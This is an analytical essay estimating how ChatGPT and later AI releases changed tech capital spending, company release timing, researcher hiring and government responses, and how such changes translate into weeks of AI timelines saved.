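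The portfolio gains only when one group of companies outperforms another, so a general rise in the market can't explain the result, and two weeks leave little time for other causes. The study is good evidence that investors noticed ChatGPT immediately. But it measures which employers investors expected AI to help, rather than how much money reached the companies developing it. The effect was separate from whether a company's own products involved AI.

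In *A trillion dollars race*, Pietrzak studied US-listed companies that mentioned ChatGPT in regulatory filings between January and May 2023. Their share prices moved more than ordinary market movements would explain. Information technology companies consistently gained, while financial and energy companies faced greater risks. This is weaker evidence about ChatGPT itself, because companies chose when to mention it and may have had other good news to report.

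Venture funding is harder to study in this way. Investors may negotiate for months before announcing a deal, so a narrow window around the release would miss most of the response, while a window wide enough to capture it would also include GPT-4's release. The yearly figures are no clearer, since private investment in AI companies fell by 8% in 2023 and did not pass its 2021 level until 2024.

A simple way to estimate the effect in dollars is to extend the earlier trend in capital spending and subtract it from what companies actually spent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the longest comparable record. They spent $73.5 billion in 2019 and almost $97 billion in 2020, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021), then $124 billion in 2021 and $127 billion in 2022. Their spending grew by 30% a year from 2019 to 2021, but by 20% a year from 2019 to 2022.

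The three companies spent $127 billion in 2023, $212 billion in 2024 and $344 billion in 2025, and they plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If their spending had grown 20% a year from 2022, they would have spent 127 × 1.2³ ≈ $219 billion in 2025, about $125 billion less than they did. This difference varies greatly with the assumed trend.

| Assumed path without the AI boom | Excess in 2023, in billions of dollars | Excess in 2024 | Excess in 2025 | Excess in 2026 (planned) |
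|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth after 2022 | 0 | 85 | 217 | 463 |
| 20% growth a year after 2022 | −25 | 29 | 125 | 327 |
| $25 billion more each year after 2021 | −47 | 13 | 120 | 341 |
| 30% growth a year after 2021 | −83 | −60 | −10 | 130 |

If the growth of 2019 to 2021 had continued, the three companies would have spent slightly more in 2025 than they did, and their actual spending would not exceed the trend until 2026. That path is hard to believe because Amazon had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic and was already cutting back by 2022. No growth at all is also unlikely, since interest rates were rising and technology budgets were tight in 2022. The two middle paths give similar results from 2024 on, with an excess of about $120 billion in 2025, but they agree partly by luck. The same method works even worse for private investment, which would have reached about $900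 billion in 2025 if the growth of 2019 to 2021 had continued.

Fitzgerald had a better baseline for Microsoft in 2023. The company had spent a steady 13% to 14% of its revenue on capital projects for years, and then the share suddenly rose by about four percentage points. Fitzgerald treated this jump as the extra spending on AI, which came to about $9 billion, or 22% of Microsoft's capital spending that year. Using a share of revenue as the baseline allows for ordinary growth in Microsoft's business. The estimate leaves out the billions that Microsoft was paying smaller companies to rent chips. Totals across companies can hide a response like Microsoft's, because Amazon was spending less on almost everything while Microsoft was spending more on AI.

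Juniewicz's estimate of AI's share of GDP also extends a past trend, using computer spending relative to GDP from 2015 to 2022, and counts all spending above that trend as AI. Juniewicz found that this spending has closely followed US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's American sales since mid-2023. This makes it fairly clear that the money went into AI, but not that ChatGPT was the reason. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable over time, as other changes affect what companies would have spent anyway.

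Several of those other changes happened at about the same time as ChatGPT:

- Higher interest rates and the retreat from pandemic spending held down investment in 2022 and 2023, so part of the later rise may be a recovery.
- Google had postponed its usual replacement of old servers. If it had returned to spending 16% of revenue, as in earlier years, it would have spent about $45 billion in 2022 instead of $31.5 billion.
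- Demand for ordinary cloud computing kept growing. Some of this growth now depends on AI, since Amazon reports that customers who buy AI services also buy more storage and networking.
- GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and already existed when ChatGPT appeared.
- AI companies began to earn large revenues. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, which gave investors a reason to spend that had little to do with a chatbot from 2022.

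Revenue from later models is difficult to separate from ChatGPT's effect, because ChatGPT helped to create the market and attracted the money that paid for those models. Subtracting all of this revenue would remove part of ChatGPT's effect, but including it would credit ChatGPT with the success of every later product.

Suppose that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have set off the same boom about three and a half months later. Epoch AI found that the four companies and Oracle together increased their capital spending by about 70% a year after GPT-4's release. At that rate, a delay of three and a half months lowers spending at any given time by about 14%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then have spent about $295 billion in 2025 instead of $344 billion. ChatGPT would account for the difference of roughly $50 billion, which is less than half of the excess over the middle trends. Its share would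 be larger if GPT-4 would have impressed far fewer people without a popular chatbot to run it.

The evidence supports a large effect on investment from the releases since late 2022 taken together, probably more than $100 billion a year by 2025 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone. There isn't enough evidence to give a precise figure for ChatGPT by itself.

### How much of the money reaches frontier research

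Most of the new computing power does not go to the companies with the best-known models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The three companies probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, while the world had between 12 million and 16 million in operation, depending on how long buyers take to install them. The share is probably still below half when the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included.

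The rest of the chips have many uses. Google uses about half of its AI computing power for cloud customers, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. Smaller AI developers also need chips, as do companies that generate images or study proteins. These uses may be valuable, but they don't directly bring more capable general AI closer.

The frontier developers also use much of their computing power to serve customers. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, split nearly equally between research and running models for users. If Anthropic and xAI split their spending the same way, research at the three companies used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power. Including Google and Meta on the same assumption would raise the share to at most about 25%. An extra $100 billion of spending on AI chips and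 data centers might therefore buy $10 billion to $25 billion of computing for frontier research.

That average may be too low for new money. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled, so the leading developers were getting a growing share. They can also take over chips that others bought, which makes those chips a kind of hardware overhang. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had built for itself.

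Private investment is more likely to reach frontier research than a cloud company's capital spending is. Of the $345 billion that went to AI companies in 2025, about $143 billion went to a category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Much of the total came from a few very large deals, such as the $40 billion that OpenAI raised. A developer can spend such money on researchers as well as chips, and can decide within weeks to start a new project. But much of the money pays for serving customers, and some goes to companies that never try to build a leading model.

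Chip supply also limits what the money can buy in the short run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory involved. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% during early 2026, so a developer with 30% more money could rent no more computing power than before. Late deliveries can even reduce spending. Microsoft, for example, lowered its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers had fallen behind.

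The leading developers can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of all AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth a year would then require AI capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

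### Could the surge reverse?

By autumn 2026, investors were less willing to reward spending for its own sake. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by a record amount after its October results, cutting its market value by almost $500 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading, and Meta's had fallen about 10% since its results the week before. Advertising and online shopping, which help pay for the companies' data centers, were growing more slowly than investors had hoped.

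The companies barely changed their spending plans. Amazon and Google kept their targets for 2026 and expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft made a small cut because of the late deliveries. By the end of October, the fall in share prices had not reduced construction, although construction is slow enough that any reduction would take time to show.

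This spending is getting harder to fund. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. A European fine and the cost of chips that Alphabet planned to sell made its quarter look worse than usual.

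Epoch AI had projected that, if trends continued, capital spending at the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. From 2023 to early 2026, their operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year, while their cash spending on equipment and buildings grew by about 70%. The companies are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its useful life. But spending that outgrows cash flow depends on lenders and shareholders, who can withdraw their support faster than a company can change its business. Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending.

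The companies have also promised to keep buying. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments equal more than four years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, though not all of them are capital spending, since they cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. Such contracts make it expensive to stop suddenly, and if revenue disappoints, a company may have to pay for capacity it can't use.

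Tech companies' past cutbacks have varied in length. Microsoft slowed its building in late 2024, gave up leases on large data centers and told investors to expect slower growth, but reversed that guidance a quarter later. Amazon's cuts after its pandemic expansion lasted two years. Private investment in AI fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, which suggests that AI companies without large businesses of their own are more vulnerable to a change in investor sentiment.

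Financial analysts expected spending to level off rather than crash. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecasts of about $1.1 trillion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2027, followed by $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If the analysts are right, the boom will have raised spending to a much higher level without permanently increasing its growth rate.

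Even a sharp fall in spending would leave most of the existing computing power in place. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centers seven to 40 years. If spending only stopped growing, companies would for some years still add chips faster than old ones wore out, and each new generation would do more work for the same price. A crash could also let surviving developers rent unwanted chips more cheaply. It would most hurt projects that need a lot of new money, such as training runs much larger than any before.

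## How rivals, new companies and governments respond

Money brings advanced AI closer only if someone decides to spend it on developing advanced AI, and some important responses to a demonstration need little new money. A rival can release a model it has already built, or move staff and computing power to a new priority. Researchers can leave an established company to found a new developer, and a government can start its own program.

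Not all of these decisions advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built, whether or not the public can use it. Releasing an existing model earlier doesn't advance the frontier directly, though the developer gains revenue and user feedback. Moving staff and chips onto stronger models can advance it within a year or two, but takes them away from other work. A new developer usually takes longer to have an effect because it has to raise money and find computing power. It advances the frontier if it tries something that existing companies would not have tried, or if it makes them work faster. State programs are probably slowest, but a government can supply things that companies struggle to get, such as permits for power plants.

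### From ChatGPT to Gemini

OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly because some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, according to Kevin Roose's account in The New York Times. The account relies on unnamed current and former employees and is reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023). In mid-November 2022, GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it early the next year along with a few chatbots. The executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an improved version of GPT-3, and hoped that users' feedback would help with the next model. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later.

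Some OpenAI employees expected the public to find ChatGPT boring. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and the company had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. ChatGPT didn't advance the frontier, since OpenAI already had a much better model. But it led other companies to change their plans, and OpenAI had little control over how much they changed them. Altman worried that too much hype would provoke regulators or raise expectations for later models, and asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to delete a tweet announcing two million users.

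Google declared its "code red" in December 2022. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disrupted the work of many groups to deal with the threat from ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May. It already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. ChatGPT made it riskier for Google to keep waiting, even though chatbots make false and offensive statements and, by answering questions directly, give people less reason to click on the advertisements that brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue.

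On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a test of Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported. It opened Bard to the public in March. An article republished by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, concludes that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". Bard fits this claim about products well.

It is less clear how much the code red sped up Bard's release. In 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, Google would have launched at about the same time anyway, and the code red made little difference to the date. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, the code red brought the release forward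 by those months. Pichai also had a reason to make Google sound close behind OpenAI.

Google then changed how it developed frontier AI, merging its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, told employees that combining the groups and backing them with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The merged group's first major project was a series of models, later named Gemini, that could handle images as well as text. The announcement does not mention ChatGPT, so the evidence for a connection is the timing and the reorganization already under way. Google might have merged the groups eventually without a competitor's success, but the code red gave it an obvious reason to do so then.

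The merger took a long time to produce results. Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, which drew complaints about inaccurate text and images, and it didn't seriously alarm OpenAI until Gemini 3, in November 2025. Altman then declared a code red of his own. He delayed advertising plans and other projects so that OpenAI could focus on improving ChatGPT, and promised a new reasoning model within a week. OpenAI must have nearly finished that model already, so the code red could have changed its release date but little else about it. Any effect on the frontier would come later, from the staff and computing power that Altman moved.

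Microsoft wanted to invest in OpenAI before ChatGPT was released, although Quartz (2025) lists its $10 billion investment among the consequences of the release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) noted that the two companies were in advanced talks in October 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that documents sent to investors had aimed to close the deal by the end of that year. ChatGPT may have raised the amount or improved OpenAI's terms. The investment mattered for frontier AI development because Microsoft (2023) promised to build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research.

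Google's earlier language models help to explain why Microsoft was interested in OpenAI. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admits to having dismissed AI laboratories while they competed at games, but Google's models changed his mind. Microsoft had needed about six months to train a copy of one of them, BERT-large, even though Google had published the design, and Scott had become "very, very worried" about the gap. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief, saying that it explained why he wanted "to do this". Google's success thus helped to bring about Microsoft's $1 billion investment that year in OpenAI, whose chatbot later alarmed Google.

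In China, Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, conceded that the bot "isn't perfect" but said Baidu was releasing it because of market demand, according to Semafor. Li showed a recorded demonstration, and Baidu's shares fell 10%. Baidu had worked on AI for years, so ChatGPT probably affected when it showed its chatbot more than whether it built one. Other Chinese companies were further behind. Baptista described a "frenzied rush" among large companies and startups to develop a rival to ChatGPT, in which companies started new programs as well as releasing products earlier.

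### Why companies release early

OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 makes sense even if it would have preferred to wait. Suppose two companies each have a chatbot and can either release it now or spend six months improving it. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars, and the other company faces the same choice.

| | The rival waits | The rival releases now |
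|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 5 | 2 |
| The company releases now | 4 | 3 |

A company that is sure its rival will wait should also wait, because it gets 5 if both wait and 4 if it releases first. If it is sure its rival will release, it should release too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. With these payoffs, it should release whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Both companies can end up with 3 instead of 5 because each feared the other would release, even if neither wanted to go first. If going first were worth 6 instead of 4, each would release now even if it knew the other would wait.

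Qi (2026) models this in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, allowing companies to release at any time. Two companies start developing AI models on the same day, and each model's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Profit is the product's value multiplied by the company's share, with later profits discounted.

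In Qi's worked example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If we read Qi's unit of time as a year, the discount rate is 10% a year and a product reaches about 63% of its maximum quality in the first year. A company with no rival would release after 2.40 years, at 91% of maximum quality. With a rival, the first release comes after 0.38 years (about five months), at 32% of maximum quality.

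The early date comes from reasoning backward. If both companies plan to release after two years, either could release a day earlier, with almost the same product, and get 70% of the market instead of half. The other would then plan to release a day before that, and so on. This stops at 0.38 years, when the product is so poor that 70% of the market for it is worth no more than 30% of the market for a product released at 2.40 years.

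The release date depends heavily on the first company's market share. If that share were 55% instead of 70%, the same equation would give a release after about a year. More competitors would bring the release forward. If there were three companies, and the first still got 70% while the other two split the remaining 30%, the first release would come after about two months.

Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38 years, but this contradicts an earlier result in the same paper, which rules out simultaneous release before 2.40 years. If both released at 0.38 years, each would get half the market for a poor product, worth about 0.15 in the model's units. A company that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 years would get about 0.21. The consistent outcome is for one company to release early and the other to wait.

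This matters because Qi uses the model to explain why AI companies release models close together. The paper's best example is November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Qi puts the four releases within six days, although the dates given run from November 12 to 24. Either span is far shorter than the gap of about two years that the corrected model predicts. Companies might release at similar times because they buy the same generations of chips, or because each holds a finished model until a competitor moves.

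Google's behavior in 2023 doesn't fit the corrected model either. Once OpenAI had gone first, Google should have had no reason to hurry, because in Qi's model the second company gets 30% of the market whether it releases the next day or two years later. In reality, a company without a product keeps losing customers, and its investors become impatient. In a more realistic model, the second company's share would shrink the longer it waited.

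The game also leaves out most of what would affect timelines. Each company releases only once, and nothing it releases changes how fast anyone develops AI. No new investors or researchers enter, neither company learns from the other's product, and revenue from the first model doesn't fund a second. Qi also assumes that a better model is always safer, which is reasonable for a chatbot that makes mistakes but not for a system that is dangerous because it is capable. The game helps explain why companies release products early, but by itself it gives no reason to think that frontier AI advances faster.

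### Researchers who move and researchers who join

New AI developers often have founders who left older ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which was reportedly seeking $300 million from investors two months after ChatGPT came out. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune (2025) describes Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence as spinoffs whose central goal is AI at or beyond human level. Goldman reported that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Thinking Machines or Meta by December 2025.

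Fortune (2025) reported in June that Meta had also been losing top researchers for a year and that its Llama 4 model, released that April, had flopped. Meta then bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at a valuation of about $30 billion. It put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, several recruits received pay packages worth at least $100 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly offered $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, who turned it down.

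Reports differ on what prompted Meta's decision. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) calls the loss of Meta's lead in open-weight models to the Chinese company DeepSeek "the real wake-up call". Reuters' *Meta deepens AI push with 'Superintelligence' lab, source says* (2025) stresses the departures and the poor reception of Llama 4. Fortune (2025) adds that several rivals had reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while Meta still had none. All of these causes involve competitors' progress, but no single demonstration explains the decision.

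The 2025 contest for researchers mostly moved people who were already working on advanced AI. If Meta hires 50 people from OpenAI, the world has the same number of researchers as before, and the new hires may get less done for a while. One analyst quoted by Fortune expected Meta's recruits to need "a period of acclimation" before they could produce more competitive models.

When a researcher changes employers, the work lost during the move can take a while to make up. If a researcher loses three months but is then 20% more productive because the new employer provides more computing power, they do 90% of a normal year's work in the first year and catch up only after 18 months. The colleagues left behind may each get more computing power, which helps make up for the departure, but they may also have lost the one person who understood an important system.

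Researchers who change companies or start new ones can still speed up frontier AI development. They carry methods between companies, so fewer teams spend months rediscovering them, and a founder may pursue an idea that a former employer rejected. A new company can also raise money from investors who could not buy a stake in the old one. The gain comes from better use of the same people, or from the chips the new money buys.

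High pay also brings new people into AI eventually. When OpenAI replaces someone who went to Meta, it may hire from a university or from a company that doesn't build advanced models. That employer then needs a replacement, and so on until someone new to AI is hired. The newcomer has less experience than the person who left OpenAI, so the effect on research is small at first. Scott made a similar point in 2019 about Microsoft, whose core deep-learning teams were very small and would need time to learn to work at scale even with more resources.

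OpenAI had only about 375 employees in early 2023, shortly after it released ChatGPT, and not all of them were researchers. Losing a few dozen people could therefore disrupt the company, and a new competitor needed only a few dozen to get started. With so few people involved, most of the early response to ChatGPT was plausibly people changing employers. Students who chose AI because of ChatGPT would have begun to join the companies in large numbers only several years later.

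### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as the leading American models. DeepSeek said R1 had cost far less to train. Quartz cites the company's figure of less than $6 million, which some observers doubted. GPT-3 had shown that an expensive model could be worth the money, but R1 suggested that developers could get similar results for less. Investors could conclude that developers would need fewer chips, or that they would buy as many as before and use them to build better models.

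Investors at first saw DeepSeek as bad news for chipmakers. US stocks lost $1 trillion, including about $600 billion from Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). Companies that buy chips reacted differently. Two days after the crash, Meta confirmed that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $39 billion in 2024, according to Oreskovic's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). Meta was reaffirming an existing plan, so DeepSeek neither caused nor reduced the increase. Zuckerberg said it was too early to tell whether cheaper methods would change how much infrastructure Meta needed.

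OpenAI's response was mostly about products. Altman called R1 impressive, promised "much better models" and added that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Heads of AI companies rarely say so plainly that a competitor has caused them to release models sooner. The statement doesn't reveal how much sooner, or whether OpenAI trained anything differently. OpenAI later announced plans for a more open model, according to Fortune (2025), a change of strategy as well as timing.

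Chinese competitors also hurried. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are on holiday, and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. The timing suggested pressure from DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Alibaba could not have trained the model from scratch in the few days after R1's release, so R1 could at most have led it to release an existing model sooner. Over the next three months, Chinese companies released many more low-cost models, and some of that work may have started because of DeepSeek.

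Meta set up four "war rooms" in response to DeepSeek, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, two worked on how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, one investigated what data DeepSeek might have used, and one looked at redesigning Meta's own models. Zuckerberg said Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances.

Borrowing a rival's methods can advance the frontier without new money. If a borrowed method halves the computing needed for a given result, a developer with the same chips has twice as much effective compute. The gain is smaller if the developer would soon have found the method itself. Meta's next model was disappointing despite the war rooms, though companies with stronger research teams may have made better use of what DeepSeek published.

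### Governments

President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's success "a wake-up call for our industries" and urged American companies to focus on winning. Meyer (2025) thought it had surprised the administration, as it had investors. But a wake-up call must also lead to more effort to shorten timelines, and the first American reaction was mainly statements. Trump even welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI, hoping American companies could find the same solution instead of spending billions.

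DeepSeek cannot have been the reason for Stargate, the $500 billion private investment that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank planned to make over four years. Trump announced it only days before the stock market fell, and a project of that size takes months to negotiate. DeepSeek may, however, have made Stargate easier to defend politically.

A state program would speed up AI most if it provided what companies could not get on their own. For example, faster approval of power plants could help every developer, and public money could support research that no company would fund. A government that only paid for chips that companies were about to buy would add much less and might raise the price for everyone else. Governments can also respond to a demonstration with safety rules, which may slow AI down. Because public budgets and construction take years, a government's first statements are poor evidence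 of how much it will eventually do.

### Announcing a model without releasing it

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview partly tests whether a developer can avoid spurring others on by limiting access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model and its unusual hacking ability but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. Competitors could not study the model's answers.

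News of the model spread despite the restriction. By April 10, Fortune was reporting that the model had found software flaws that people had missed for 27 years and had prompted an emergency meeting with the heads of major Wall Street firms. An announcement can change beliefs without a public product if people trust the evidence, and the chosen organizations could check Anthropic's claims on their own software.

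There is less evidence that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos changed rivals' programs. OpenAI must already have been developing its comparable model, GPT-5.5, by then. It might have released GPT-5.5 earlier than planned, but we can't tell from the dates alone. Stronger evidence would resemble what came out about Google in December 2022: a memo, a reassignment of staff, or a project that managers dropped to make room for a new one.

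Restricting a model also changes how companies compete for customers. In the release game, the first company gains by taking most of the market. A company that announces a model but does not sell it leaves the market open, so a rival loses fewer customers by waiting. But the rival now knows that the product is possible and that customers want it, and it can sell to everyone the first company turned away. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with added safeguards, so the public waited only about two months.

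## From extra spending to months saved

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much new money, early releases and rival programs change the date when advanced AI arrives. The best-known attempt is an argument between two people in the comments under a forum post in early 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both were guessing, but they gave their reasons, and a short formula reproduces a good part of their figures.

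### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended this work against the criticism that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer.

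Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this "totally unreasonable" and asked how large total investment was. Habryka estimated $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. About $100 billion of that was in startups and other new organizations, and the rest was inside companies like Google and Microsoft.

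Another commenter thought these totals were inflated. The commenter calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people to work on AI, when each had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The 2023 totals for private investment and data-center spending fit the lower half of Habryka's range better, even though they include many projects unrelated to AI.

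Much of the disagreement disappeared once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

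Habryka's answer was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected a good part of the money to go directly toward AGI, so he counted it as three to five times as potent as other AI investment. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. For example, a 10% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year would add about five weeks to his average estimate.

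Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported that it had the fastest-growing user base ever. That report relied on the doubtful estimate of 100 million users.

In a footnote he added to the post long afterward, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and shortened timelines by a few days. For example, if progress runs 0.3% faster for four years, it ends up a little over four days ahead. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top 10.

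### A one-time rise in inputs

Christiano suggested asking how much investment had moved forward in time, and how far, rather than counting dollars. A simple model can convert one measure into the other.

Suppose the inputs to AI research, mainly computing power, grow by a factor of G every year, and advanced AI arrives when they reach some level X. If inputs start at I, they reach X after t years, where

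I × Gᵗ = X

Now suppose a demonstration raises inputs by a fraction f and they stay that much higher, while growth continues at the old rate. This is a level shift. Inputs now reach X after a shorter time, s:

(1 + f) × I × Gˢ = X

Dividing the first equation by the second gives G^(t − s) = 1 + f, so the time saved is

t − s = ln(1 + f) / ln(G) years

The time saved is how long inputs would have taken to grow by the same fraction without the demonstration. It doesn't depend on X, so a 5% rise in inputs saves the same amount of time whether advanced AI is three years away or twenty.

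| Yearly growth in inputs (G) | Weeks saved by a 2% rise | Weeks saved by a 5% rise | Weeks saved by a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A given percentage increase in inputs saves less time the faster inputs are already growing. If inputs grow tenfold a year, a 5% increase saves about eight days, because developers would have reached the same level by then without it.

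Christiano didn't give a growth rate, but saving one week from a 2% rise implies that inputs grow 2.8-fold a year, and saving two weeks from a 5% rise implies 3.6-fold growth. Both rates are close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. So Christiano's one to two weeks is about right for a lasting rise of 2% to 5%. Saving four weeks, the top of his wider range, would require a rise of nearly 9% if inputs grew threefold a year.

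With Habryka's multiplier, 2% to 5% extra spending has the same effect as 6% to 25%. At threefold annual growth, that saves 2.8 to 10.6 weeks. To reach 8 to 16 weeks, he had to include the chance of a much larger effect on the race.

G in the formula should reflect growth in computing power, which is much faster than growth in spending because each dollar buys more computing power every year. Capital spending by the largest data-center builders has grown by about 70% a year, and using that rate (G = 1.7) would overstate the time saved by a 5% rise, putting it at almost five weeks. Spending is growing even faster at the developers closest to the frontier. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

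### Faster growth

A demonstration might instead cause a rate shift, in which inputs grow faster from then on and the lead widens every year. If inputs must increase by a factor of R before advanced AI arrives, the wait is ln(R) / ln(G) years. Raising the growth factor from G to H therefore saves

ln(R) / ln(G) − ln(R) / ln(H) years

If inputs need to rise a thousandfold to reach advanced AI, that takes 5.0 years at fourfold yearly growth and 4.3 years at fivefold growth, a saving of about 8 months. The saving depends on how much inputs need to rise, with the same change in growth saving less than 3 months for a tenfold rise and more than 16 months for a millionfold rise.

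The next table compares a one-time rise with one that repeats every year. In each case, inputs initially grow fourfold a year and must increase a thousandfold.

| Size of the rise | Weeks saved if it happens once | Weeks saved if it happens every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 8.4 | 36 |

Going from 2% to 5%, the low and high ends of Christiano's range, multiplies the time saved by about two and a half. Repeating the rise every year multiplies it by four or five. If ChatGPT added Christiano's 5% to growth every year, the time saved would be almost nine weeks, which is within Habryka's range without any of Habryka's other assumptions. Whether the extra growth continues therefore matters more than whether the first year's increase was $10 billion or $20 billion.

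Many realistic cases lie in between, since faster growth may last a few years and then stop. Each year of fivefold rather than fourfold growth leaves inputs 25% higher, which saves just under two months.

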